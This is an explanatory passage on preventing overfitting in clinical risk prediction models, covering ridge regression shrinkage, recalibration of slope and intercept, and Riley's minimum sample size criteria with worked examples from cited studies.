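In ridge regression, a larger λ pulls predictions closer to the average risk. Researchers usually choose λ by cross-validation, so they don't need to set patients aside for calibration. Ridge regression can shrink a poorly supported effect more than a well-supported one, whereas recalibrating the slope afterwards multiplies all effects by the same factor.

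Shrinkage did well in the larger samples of Ebrahim's simulation. With 3,000 patients and event rates of 10% or 30%, ridge regression without recalibration had the lowest ICI in five of eight scenarios. With 200 patients, FLIC, which shrinks effects more weakly, was still clearly overconfident. Ridge regression cannot always be fitted at that size, because the software needs at least three events and about 6% of samples have fewer at a 3% event rate.

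If a model's developers did not shrink its estimated effects, later users have to correct the slope as well as the intercept. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* notes that refitting only the intercept is typically not enough for a model built on a small sample, because the model is probably overfitted.

The other preventive measure is to collect enough patients. Riley and colleagues proposed calculating a minimum number for each new regression model, using three criteria:

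- The expected shrinkage factor, which is about the same as the calibration slope on new patients, should be at least 0.9.
- The model's apparent R², a measure of how well the predictors explain the outcome, should exceed its value after correction for overfitting by no more than 0.05.
- The sample should be large enough to estimate the overall event rate to within about five percentage points.

For the first criterion, the number of patients is

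n = k / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

where k is the number of fitted predictor effects, S is the target shrinkage factor and R² is the expected strength of the model, on a scale whose maximum depends on the event rate. With ten predictor effects, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.10, the formula gives about 850 patients. If R² is only 0.05, it gives about 1,750, because weak predictors are harder to tell apart from noise.

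The required sample size therefore depends heavily on the R² that researchers assume. *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings* gives a minimum of 341 patients with 32 deaths for updating one of its models, which has ten predictor effects. That calculation assumes an R² of 0.380, and the maximum possible on the formula's scale is about 0.46 at the model's death rate of 9.2%. *Diabetic retinopathy progression in patients under monitoring for treatment or vision loss* gives 1,810 patients with 293 events for a much weaker model with 19 predictors.

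Researchers also use the method for recalibration. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* uses the R² criterion to calculate a sample size of 1,619 patients for one model. The calculation counts all the original model's parameters, which makes sense for a complete refit. Refitting only an intercept and slope should need fewer patients because it estimates only two parameters.

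The criteria limit overfitting only on average. An expected slope of 0.9 is at the edge of the range Ebrahim accepted, so many samples of the minimum size would fall outside it. In the core scenarios, the criteria required between 323 and 1,845 patients. At a 3% event rate, at least half of the samples of 3,000 patients still did not give a weakly calibrated model.
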